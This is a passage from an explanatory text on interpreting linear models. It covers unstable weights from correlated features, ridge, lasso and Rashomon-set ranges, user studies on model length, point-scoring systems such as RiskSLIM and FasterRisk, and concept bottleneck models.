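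They then repeated the fits with 200 cases per feature. The weights varied much less, and the models predicted well, explaining about 74 per cent of the variance in both the training and test data. But the average weights hardly changed and were still physically inconsistent, alternating between positive and negative across similar features. For example, the mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass had weights with opposite signs, although the two features are strongly correlated and their correlations with the critical temperature have the same sign.

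The split into a shared part and a difference generalises to any set of features, which can be rewritten as uncorrelated mixtures called eigenmodes, or principal components. The variance of each eigenmode is its eigenvalue. Least squares divides each eigenmode's covariance with the outcome by its eigenvalue, so mixtures that hardly vary can have huge effects on the weights. When features are alike, these are the mixtures that subtract them from each other. Sharma and colleagues plotted eigenmodes from both data sets and found that the signs alternated more as the eigenvalue decreased.

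The same analysis explains why a model with such unstable weights can predict well. Moving the weights along an eigenmode increases the mean squared error by its eigenvalue times the square of the distance moved. The smallest eigenvalue in the superconductor data is about 0.00005, so changing the 81 weights by a typical amount of 1.1 each, in the right pattern of increases and decreases, would raise the error on the training data by only 0.005. Always guessing the average gives an error of 1 on this scale.

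Sharma and colleagues showed that weights on engineered features can be unstable and hard to explain even when the model predicts well. Their condition of physical consistency is more debatable. The geometric mean of the atomic masses equals the ordinary mean when all the masses are the same, and falls further below it as they become more unequal. Weights of opposite sign on the two means could therefore measure how unequal the masses are, just as the lender's two balances measured a trend. But the superconductor model also contains standard deviations and ranges of the same masses, and no reader could work out from the weights on ten overlapping features how atomic mass affects its predictions.

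### Dropping and merging features

Modellers have several ways to get more readable weights from correlated features. The table shows what they do to the lender's two balances.

| Method | Weight on recent balance | Weight on yearly balance | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.74 | −0.26 | 25.6% |
| Ridge with α = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 24.5% |
| Lasso with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 24.0% |
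| Yearly balance dropped | 0.50 | none | 25.0% |
| Negative weights forbidden | 0.50 | 0 | 25.0% |
| Both balances averaged into one feature | 0.24 | 0.24 | 23.1% |

The simplest remedy is to drop one of the features. Without yearly balance, recent balance has a weight of 0.50, which equals its correlation with repayment, and the model loses only 0.6 percentage points of explained variance. The weight is now stable and easy to interpret, but its meaning has changed. It now describes how predicted repayment differs between borrowers with different recent balances, whatever their balances were earlier in the year.

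Dropping one of two correlated features is harmless when they measure nearly the same thing. It can be harmful when they are distinct. For example, dropping age from the flu model would reverse the sign of the weight on vaccination. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) adds that health care researchers often want to keep every feature, because each has its own clinical interpretation and might lead to a different recommendation.

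Keeping all the features and reporting them as a group avoids this loss. The lender can report that a borrower who is one standard deviation higher on both balances scores 0.49 higher. With 100 borrowers, the standard error of the sum of the two weights is about 0.09, compared with 0.28 for either weight alone. Ridge gives nearly the same sum, 0.46. The child-welfare display similarly added up the contributions of age bands. Grouping makes the explanation more stable without changing any prediction, but it cannot show which balance matters, and somebody has to decide which features belong together. It can also hide a trend, because the sum doesn't describe the contribution for a borrower whose recent balance is high and whose yearly balance is low.

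Principal components are a more drastic way of merging features. They are uncorrelated, so their weights don't have inflated variances, but it is hard to find out what they mean. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, where they compared three sets of features for the same simulated liquid. The numbers are correlations between predicted and actual movement. The models with five or two components use the components most correlated with movement.

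| Features | Least squares, all features | Ridge, all features | Five components | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 general descriptions of distances and angles | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 120 averages of density, energy and cell perimeter, partly split by particle type | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 60 averages of six physical properties | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The low value of 0.35 is due to severe overfitting, so multicollinearity can sometimes harm predictions as well as interpretation. Every component built from the 276 general features mixed all of them. One component closely followed local density, but most of the others had no clear physical meaning. Two components were almost enough with the 60 physical features, and the more important one described how tightly the surrounding particles were packed. The choice of features mattered more for interpretation than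 the method of merging them.

Sometimes redefining a feature is enough. If ages from 20 to 70 are measured from 45, age and its square are uncorrelated, and the inflation factor falls from about 50 to 1 while the fitted curve stays the same. The lender could also replace yearly balance with the change in balance. This keeps all the information and gives each weight a meaning that a loan officer would recognise, but somebody has to notice what the difference between two features measures.

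### Ridge, lasso and sign constraints

Ridge regression keeps every feature and reduces the variation in the weights. In the data of Sharma and colleagues, with α = 0.1 and only ten cases per feature, it made the weights differ much less from sample to sample and removed most of the alternating signs. It also predicted slightly better on new cases than least squares did. A weight's inflation factor is λ/(λ + α)² averaged over the eigenmodes, where λ is a mode's eigenvalue and each mode counts in proportion to how much the feature takes part in it. This expression is never larger than 1/(4α), so neither is the inflation factor. An α of 0.025 therefore keeps every factor at 10 or below. Sharma and colleagues found that the largest factor stayed near 1/(4α) over a wide range of α in their two data sets, and saw the same general behaviour in five others, on subjects such as wine quality and online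 news.

Weights that are stable between samples can still depend on the modeller's choices. In the 2025 study with 276 features, the order and signs of the weights changed chaotically as α increased over several orders of magnitude, while accuracy stayed almost the same. The weights became stable only when α was above about 0.1, where accuracy also started to fall. Modellers usually choose the α that gives the best predictions, but when accuracy is flat, this gives them little basis for deciding which weights to believe. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpretation.

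Another problem with treating ridge weights as a correction is that, as α becomes very large, they become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the outcome. A strong penalty therefore brings back the one-feature-at-a-time comparison, which is misleading in the flu example. The method itself partly causes the signs of ridge weights and correlations to agree, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the signs are right.

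Ridge also divides a weight among copies of a feature. If a feature has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, ridge with α = 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.45 when it appears once, but 0.24 to each copy when it appears twice. Ranking features by their ridge weights can therefore make a property with ten near-identical summaries look unimportant next to a property with only one.

The lasso gets its zero weights by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. In the lender's case, a penalty of 0.1 keeps recent balance and discards yearly balance. This choice depends on a difference of 0.05 between two correlations, so it doesn't show that only recent balance matters. In a sample where yearly balance had the slightly stronger correlation, the lasso would keep it and discard recent balance. Something similar may have happened in the child-welfare model, also a lasso regression, where an age band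 could have a large contribution while age had none.

The lasso doesn't reliably remove duplicates either. In the 2025 study of glassy liquids, its models with three, four, five and seven features typically contained two angular features with a correlation of 0.99. Predictions also got worse with fewer features. Their correlation with actual movement fell from 0.88 with all 276 features to 0.74 with ten and 0.61 with five. A short list is easier to remember, but a feature with zero weight may still be relevant. The elastic net, which combines the penalties of ridge and lasso, did no better than the lasso at any given number of features.

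The modeller can also forbid signs that seem wrong. If the lender requires every balance to have a weight of zero or more, yearly balance gets a weight of exactly zero, as if the lender had dropped it. Such constraints can prevent embarrassing explanations, and they can reduce the effect of chance when there is good reason to expect a certain sign. But readers can't learn anything about the data from a sign that the modeller imposed. A constraint can also remove a useful correction, such as the one for breakfast in the diabetes model. In the lender's case, it removes the information about rising and falling balances.

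### Ranges over near-equally accurate models

All these methods produce a single list of weights, which doesn't show that other lists would have predicted about as well. A modeller can instead report how much each weight varies among all the good models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines good models as those whose expected error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

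Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, set the limit as a percentage of the best model's error. They show that for linear regression and ridge, the set depends only on the variances and covariances of the features and the outcome. For standardised features and least squares, the range of one weight follows directly:

best weight ± √(ε × smallest mean squared error × inflation factor)

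The lender's smallest error is 0.744 and the inflation factor is 10.3. With ε = 5 per cent, the weight on recent balance can be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.36, and the weight on yearly balance from −0.87 to 0.36. The sum of the two weights stays between 0.29 and 0.68. So every linear model within 5 per cent of the best gives recent balance a positive weight and gives a higher score to people with higher balances overall, but the weight on yearly balance is positive in some of these models and negative in others.

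Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, call such a range a hacking interval. They want it to show whether another honest researcher could have reached a different conclusion by making different but reasonable choices. They prove that, when the error measure corresponds to a likelihood, the interval equals a standard kind of confidence interval for a suitable choice of error limit. In the lender's case, a limit of 1 per cent gives a range of one standard error on either side of the estimate with 100 borrowers, and ten standard errors with 10,000. More data narrow a confidence interval, but they do not narrow the hacking interval if the modeller keeps the 1 per cent limit.

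Trying a few fitting methods can make this range look too small. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) uses a two-feature regression on 30 cases, in which the near-equally accurate models form an ellipse. Elastic-net models with different penalty settings cover only part of it. Coker and colleagues give a larger example, with 19 measurements of 40 winged aphids. The task was to choose four measurements that preserve as much as possible of the structure of all 19. A set that shared no measurements with the best four lost only 0.59 points more on a 100-point scale. Each of the 19 measurements appeared in at least one set within 1.66 points of the best. This example had no outcome to predict, but it shows that a feature's absence from the best subset may be only weak evidence against its usefulness.

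One drawback of ranges is that somebody must choose ε, and a large ε can make the sign of every weight uncertain. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) argues that a range of possible importance values gives no estimate of a feature's importance. Separate ranges also don't show how weights depend on each other. If the lender gave recent balance and yearly balance the lowest weights in their ranges, the model would no longer be good. Dong and Rudin therefore plot the importance of two features against each other, which can show that one matters only when the other doesn't.

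No simple formula gives the best sparse model, so a program has to search through combinations of features. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects many near-optimal sparse models and counts how often each feature appears. Features that appear in nearly all of the models are hard to replace, while those that appear in only some may have correlated substitutes. In an experiment where the researchers knew which features mattered, the features that appeared most often closely matched the true ones.

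A range can keep a reader from reading a meaning into an ambiguous weight, though it doesn't supply one. It also gives the modeller a reason to look for a more readable model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions this opportunity, along with the worry that equally accurate models may disagree about individual cases. The lender's model with recent balance alone has an error less than 1 per cent above the minimum. If the lender considers that difference negligible, it doesn't have to use the least-squares model and explain to loan officers why a high yearly balance counts against a borrower.

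## How many features a person can follow

A spam filter may count how often each of 100,000 words occurs in a message and give each word its own weight. The features are ordinary words, and with enough training messages the weights may be stable too, but nobody can look at the model and see what it will do with a given message. A loan officer can take in all three terms of the lender's model at once. Both models compute a weighted sum, so the difference must come from the number of terms.

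### Why a long sum is hard to follow

Suppose a message contains 210 different words, and the filter's intercept is zero. Ten of the words contribute −0.2 each to the score, and the other 200 contribute +0.02 each. The ten add up to −2.0 and the 200 to +4.0, so the score is +2.0 and the probability of spam is 88 per cent. A display of the ten largest contributions by magnitude would show only evidence that the message is harmless, and those ten alone would give a spam probability of 12 per cent.

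No single word explains the result either. Removing one of the 200 words lowers the probability by only about a fifth of a percentage point, but together they decide the outcome. How much a contribution of +0.02 matters depends on how many other contributions there are and whether they are positive or negative, which a reader cannot learn by studying the words one by one.

Weights also become harder to interpret as features are added. Each weight describes how the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay fixed, so a careful reader has to know which features overlap. The number of pairs that could overlap grows from three with three features to about five billion with a hundred thousand.

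### Features in the model and features in one case

Lipton's point that every feature with a nonzero weight contributes in every case holds for features such as age or income, which are rarely zero. But most word counts are zero in any one message, and a count of zero contributes nothing. For the message above, a reader has 210 contributions to consider instead of 100,000.

The same happens in small models with yes/no features. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a five-feature model that predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous. Four features are odours (almond, anise, foul and none) and the fifth is a broad gill. Each mushroom in these data has only one odour, so at most two features are active at a time.

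This saving depends on measuring contributions from zero. Measuring them from the average message, as Rousseeuw recommends, gives every absent word a small contribution, because the average message contains a little of that word. The reader then has 100,000 contributions to follow again, most of them tiny.

The features active in a blocked message are enough for someone handling a complaint about that message, but not for someone approving the filter, because later messages will contain other words. If a word with a badly chosen weight occurs in one message out of 10,000, a reviewer who checks the explanations of 50 random messages has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing that weight.

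### Two features or eight

The largest test of whether shorter linear models help people is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. The shorter version of the model had two features:

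price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer version kept these numbers and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82 per cent of the variance in prices. They gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the experiment, after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Each participant saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with or without its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight characteristics, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

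In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations as estimated from the published test statistics. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers had not preregistered this last comparison, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment.

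Being able to guess the model's output did not make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, final estimates were about as far from the model's predictions in the group that saw two features and their weights as in the group that saw eight features and no weights. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

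The researchers used the last apartment to test whether people would correct a serious error. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet to exploit the formula's large weight on bathrooms. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the excessive price than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it was the opposite of what advocates of readable models would expect.

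The other experiments examined this result from several sides.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the country | People corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they knew about the model | No significant difference |
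| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only, and half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. Visible weights give people more numbers to read, which may distract them from the odd combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's output. Those who saw the weights guessed a high number because they understood the formula, and this number was in front of them when they estimated the price. Those who didn't see the weights tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

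The third experiment fits both explanations, since people had already looked at each apartment and had their own estimate in front of them. In the fourth, people were not asked to guess the model's output, and visible weights still did harm, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Anchoring on that guess therefore can't fully explain the harm. When people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between visible and hidden weights disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For another invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

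A model with few features and visible weights made it easier for people to predict the model's output, but it did not help them decide when to trust that output. The number of features also seemed to have little effect on whether people corrected large errors, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model.

These results may not apply to a loan officer. The participants were not experts, had known the model for a few minutes, and dealt with one kind of prediction. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The negative weight may have confused people more than the number of features did. Readable weights did help the researchers, who knew which apartments the model would overprice because they could read the $350,000 next to "bathrooms". They had time to look for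 a weakness, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

### Choosing the more accurate model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave a different task to a similar group, 796 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Each worker made ten choices. The explanations were bar charts showing between one and 19 of the most important features.

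The number of bars had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly. The estimate was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

This doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, because people can find it easier to calculate a model's output without getting better at judging its quality. It is also weak evidence that length is harmless. Dinu and colleagues gave some workers charts with random importance values as a control, and these workers chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for workers who saw the real weights of a ridge regression and 54 per cent for those who saw the weights of a lasso. If the charts for linear models were no more useful than random ones, shortening them could hardly have made a difference. The best result, 62 per cent, came from SHAP charts of more complex models.

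### When software does the adding

Part of the difficulty of a long sum is arithmetic, which a computer can do. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) separates the arithmetic from the work of judging the features. In its experiment, 125 people looked at photographs and guessed which of four kinds of scene an image classifier had predicted. Three groups used a linear explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as objects that may appear in a room. They marked the concepts they saw, and software added up the weights and displayed a score for each scene. A fourth group saw ten example images per scene instead.

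| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | none to mark | 60.0% |

The percentages for predictions assume that people with a linear explanation chose the scene with the highest score. With longer lists, people took more time, an extra half-minute for 32 concepts, and overlooked more of what was in the picture. Their predictions got neither better nor worse.

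The participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the classifier. Most chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. The researchers recommend staying below 32. That reasonably reflects what people prefer, but it isn't a measured limit on what they can do, since participants given 32 concepts predicted as well as those given eight. The recommendation also applies to features that people have to judge for themselves, such as concepts in a photograph, rather than features they are given, such as a loan applicant's late payments.

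### Length compared with other kinds of complexity

Adding features is one of several ways to make a model harder to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared some of these ways in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using sets of rules instead of weighted sums. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive.

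Each extra line in a set of rules added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Accuracy barely changed, probably because the instructions were to put accuracy before speed. An extra line adds little time because the reader can scan for the line that applies and skip the rest. In a linear model, the reader has to include every active feature in the weighted sum, so an extra term probably adds more than a second.

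Linear models also have an advantage when people want to know whether changing an input would affect the answer. When Lage and colleagues varied the length of rules, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer this kind of question than to work out the answer in the first place. In a linear model where no two features use the same input, changing one input changes only one contribution, however many others there are.

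Formulas are closer to linear models than rules are. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to questions such as what a formula's output would be, or whether it could become negative. They multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

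interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Length counts every variable, constant and operation. An extra term in a linear model adds one variable, one weight, one multiplication and one addition, so it lowers the score by 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 points. Taking the sine of a variable lowers it by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points. The survey contained no logarithms, but if they are as hard to read as sines, removing one feature by taking the logarithm of another makes the formula harder to read.

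These numbers are rough. The fitted model explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and it can't be extended to a hundred terms because the survey's formulas were short. Virgolin and colleagues also found their respondents mainly at universities and through a mathematics forum, where people are more comfortable with logarithms and sines than people at a lender would be.

### What memory limits imply

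People who argue for short models often appeal to the psychologist George Miller, who proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. This doesn't imply that a linear model should have at most seven features, because a reader with a list in front of them doesn't have to remember it. Someone adding up 30 contributions on paper needs to keep track only of the running total and the next number.

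A single item can also contain a lot of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember until one sees them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a doctor may treat "signs of infection" as one item where a layperson sees a temperature, a pulse and a white-cell count.

None of the experiments found a threshold at seven. People guessed the apartment model's output much better with two features than with eight, and 32 concepts caused no difficulty when software did the adding. Memory limits matter more when a reader has to compare parts of a model, because a list on a screen leaves the reader to notice, for example, that two contributions cancel or that a combination of values is strange.

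### Point-scoring systems

Doctors and courts have long used linear models that fit on an index card. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one in 1928 that gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. In a point-scoring system, or risk score, all weights are small whole numbers, and a table converts the total into a probability.

CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more give one point each, and a previous stroke gives two. The risk is 1.9 per cent for 0 points, 4.0 per cent for 2 points and 18.2 per cent for the maximum of 6. Each point adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of stroke.

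A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other scores are made by training a logistic regression and rounding its weights, which can make the model much worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lasso model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the largest weight shrinks by almost a third and half of the features drop out of the model.

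Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding afterwards by searching for the best whole-number weights directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

average loss + C₀ × number of features with nonzero weights

where the loss for one case is log(1 + e^(−y × score)), and y is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The loss is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side of zero, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. C₀ is the price of a feature. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature has to reduce the average loss by more than 0.01 to earn its place. The weights must come from a permitted set, such as the whole numbers from −5 to 5.

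The user can add other requirements. A hospital might allow at most ten features or three age cutoffs, or require any model with a feature for being male to include one for high blood pressure. When the search finishes, it proves that no permitted model has a lower objective value. If the result predicts badly, the hospital knows that its requirements are too strict and that a better search wouldn't have helped.

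Proving that a model is optimal takes a lot of computing time, because 36 features with eleven permitted values for each weight give more than 10³⁷ combinations. FasterRisk is faster but does not prove optimality. It first looks for accurate sparse models with ordinary decimal weights, then swaps single features to collect alternatives that are nearly as good. Finally, it multiplies the weights of each model by up to 20 different factors and rounds the results. It rounds one weight at a time, choosing the next to offset errors from earlier rounding.

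On six data sets, FasterRisk ranked cases better than RiskSLIM and several methods based on rounding. RiskSLIM often failed to finish within 15 minutes, and on credit data from FICO it timed out for every model with more than one feature. These tests compared point-scoring systems with each other, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender or a hospital would gain from a longer model.

Two of the scores that FasterRisk produced each use five features to estimate whether a breast lesion is malignant in patients having a biopsy.

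| Feature | Points in one score | Points in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| AUC on test data | 0.853 | 0.859 |

A 62-year-old with an oval lesion and a circumscribed margin gets −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points from the score that includes oval shape, which corresponds to a risk of 13.8 per cent. The other score gives −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 point, or 21.9 per cent. A doctor could check either sum in seconds and would have no reason to suspect that the other score gives a different risk. Liu and colleagues present the choice between such models as an advantage, since doctors can pick the one that best fits their knowledge. The existence of several such models also means that a short list of features can look more definitive than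 it is, as it can when the lasso chooses among near-duplicate features.

Both papers support their claims of readability by citing the long and wide use of such scores rather than an experiment with readers. Liu and colleagues also print examples so that readers can judge for themselves. People can add five small whole numbers more easily than five decimals, but the apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that they also notice more errors.

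### The lender's model in points

The lender's weights are 0.8 for each late payment, 2.0 for the debt-to-income ratio and −0.5 for each year in the current job. If one point stands for 0.4 log-odds, the lender divides each weight by 0.4 and gets 2, 5 and −1.25. A finer scale would push the debt-to-income weight over the limit of 5 points per feature.

Two of these numbers need rounding. The weight of −1.25 becomes −1 point per year. Five points per unit of the debt ratio is the same as one point per 0.2, and the card counts only full steps of 0.2. The intercept needs no points, because the table that converts points into probabilities can include it:

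score = −3.0 + 0.4 × points

Compare the applicant from the earlier examples with another who has more late payments but a longer time in the job.

| | Original applicant | Other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 8 |
| Exact score | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Exact probability of default | 20% | 14% |
| Points | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 |
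| Score from points | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Probability from points | 20% | 27% |

The card is exactly right for the original applicant only because two rounding errors happen to cancel. Rounding the debt ratio down removes 0.2 from the score, and rounding the weight on time in the job adds 0.2. The other applicant's debt ratio has no rounding error, but the missing quarter of a point per year adds up to 2 points over eight years, or 0.8 log-odds. This almost doubles the estimated risk, and the card ranks the two applicants in the wrong order. A cautious lender who refuses everyone above 15 per cent risk would accept this applicant under the exact model and refuse them under the card.

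Changing the table doesn't solve the problem. If the lender lowers every score by 0.4 to make up for the underrated job years, the original applicant falls to 14 per cent and the other to 20 per cent, and the cautious lender gets both decisions wrong.

A different scale might work better. If one point stands for 0.5 log-odds, time in the job is exactly −1 point per year and debt is exactly 4 points per unit, but a late payment has to be rounded from 1.6 points to 2. The best scale depends on how the features vary among real applicants, so FasterRisk tries many. RiskSLIM uses one point per unit of log-odds, and at that scale the lender would have to either double the weight on time in the job or remove it.

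Rounding does the least harm when it changes a weight by less than random variation in the data would. For the apartment model, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues replaced each weight with a round number within a quarter of its standard error. This method allows decimals rather than forcing every weight to be a small whole number, but it removes digits that the data didn't support.

### Subtotals

A modeller who doesn't want to remove features can group their contributions, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Suppose the lender has a larger model with 30 features and an intercept of −2.0, and it gives an applicant these contributions:

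| Group | Features | Sum of positive contributions | Sum of negative contributions | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 8 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Debt | 9 | +1.5 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Work and income | 7 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Account balances | 6 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The subtotals add up to +0.6, so the score is −1.4. A loan officer can see that payment history is the main reason for concern and that work and income count in the applicant's favour. The officer could learn about as much from the three-feature model, but here the officer can also open a group to see what is in it.

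The debt subtotal is misleading because large positive and negative contributions cancel, so someone who reads only the subtotal would think that debt hardly matters for this applicant. The applicant may have heavy credit-card debt and a nearly repaid mortgage, and if the weight on the mortgage is wrong, a reader can't tell from the subtotal. Showing the positive and negative sums separately takes two columns and makes the cancellation visible.

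Each subtotal is also a new feature, a weighted sum of others, and readers have to understand what it stands for. "Account balances" is easy to understand. The 100,000 words of a spam filter are harder to sort, because a word like "free" could belong under money, politics or software, and a group of 20,000 words may not have an accurate name.

There is little direct evidence on whether subtotals help. The child-welfare project didn't test the effect of merging its age bands by itself. In the experiments with aliens, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination of conditions had a name and its own definition than when it was written out inside the rules. Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster. People had to find the definition, apply it and return to the rule, whereas subtotals are already calculated. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recognisable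 intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. A lender could test subtotals cheaply by showing some loan officers the 30 contributions and others the four group subtotals, and including a few applicants whose debts cancel.

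## Features produced by neural networks and language models

The breast-cancer scores rely on a radiologist to look at the lesion and record whether it is oval. If a neural network processes the scan instead, the feature can keep its name, but no reader can follow the calculation that turns pixels into "oval shape: 0.9". Readers can't check the 0.9 the way a loan officer can check "late payments: 2" by counting late instalments, so they need other evidence that the number reflects whether the lesion is oval.

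Features of this kind have four main sources, which differ in how a feature gets its name.

| Source | What goes in | Where the name comes from | Linear model on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Images or other raw data, with annotated concepts for training | People choose the concepts before training | One weight per concept and class |
| Sparse layer over deep features | Images or text | Readers guess it from examples | An elastic net replaces the network's last layer |
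| Sparse autoencoder | Another network's internal activity | Software writes a label after training | Logistic regression, often with few nonzero weights |
| Questions to a language model | Texts such as clinical notes | The question is the name | Logistic regression on the answers |

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, a neural network predicts named concepts from the raw input, and a second model, usually linear, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design, which *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces to classifiers from 2009 that used named attributes. Koh and colleagues compare it to feature engineering, except that a network learns the rule for each feature instead of a person writing it by hand.

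One of their tasks was to identify 200 bird species in a set of 11,788 photographs. The concepts were 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second stage was a logistic regression. They trained the two stages in three ways:

- Independent: the network learns to predict the attributes, and the logistic regression learns from the true attributes. The regression receives the network's scores only when the model is in use.
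- Sequential: the network learns first, and the regression then learns from the network's scores.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising the error on species plus λ times the error on concepts.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network without concepts | 17.5% | – |

An error of 3.4 per cent on 112 attributes means about four wrong attributes per photograph. The second task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten findings that radiologists use. The bottlenecks were at least as accurate as a standard network on this task, though their second stage was a small neural network.

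The bird concepts mean something slightly different from their names. Because the annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. The feature "black wings" therefore means "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", and training encourages a high score for a crow even when its wings are out of sight.

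The joint model is more accurate than the other two, although all three use the same list of concepts. Slightly better concept predictions could explain part of the improvement, but the scores might also contain information about the species that is unrelated to the concepts' names.

### How a wing score can identify a species

Suppose that two bird species both have wings, so the true value of the concept "wings" is 1 for both. The network outputs 0.90 for every bird of the first species and 0.95 for every bird of the second. The linear layer gives "wings" a weight of 200 and has an intercept of −185, which amounts to measuring the score from 0.925:

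first species: 200 × (0.90 − 0.925) = −5

second species: 200 × (0.95 − 0.925) = +5

The probability of the second species is 0.7 per cent in one case and 99.3 per cent in the other. The classifier separates the birds almost perfectly using a property that they share. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the concept's score carries information about the outcome beyond the property it is named after. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because both scores round to 1 and so count as correct.

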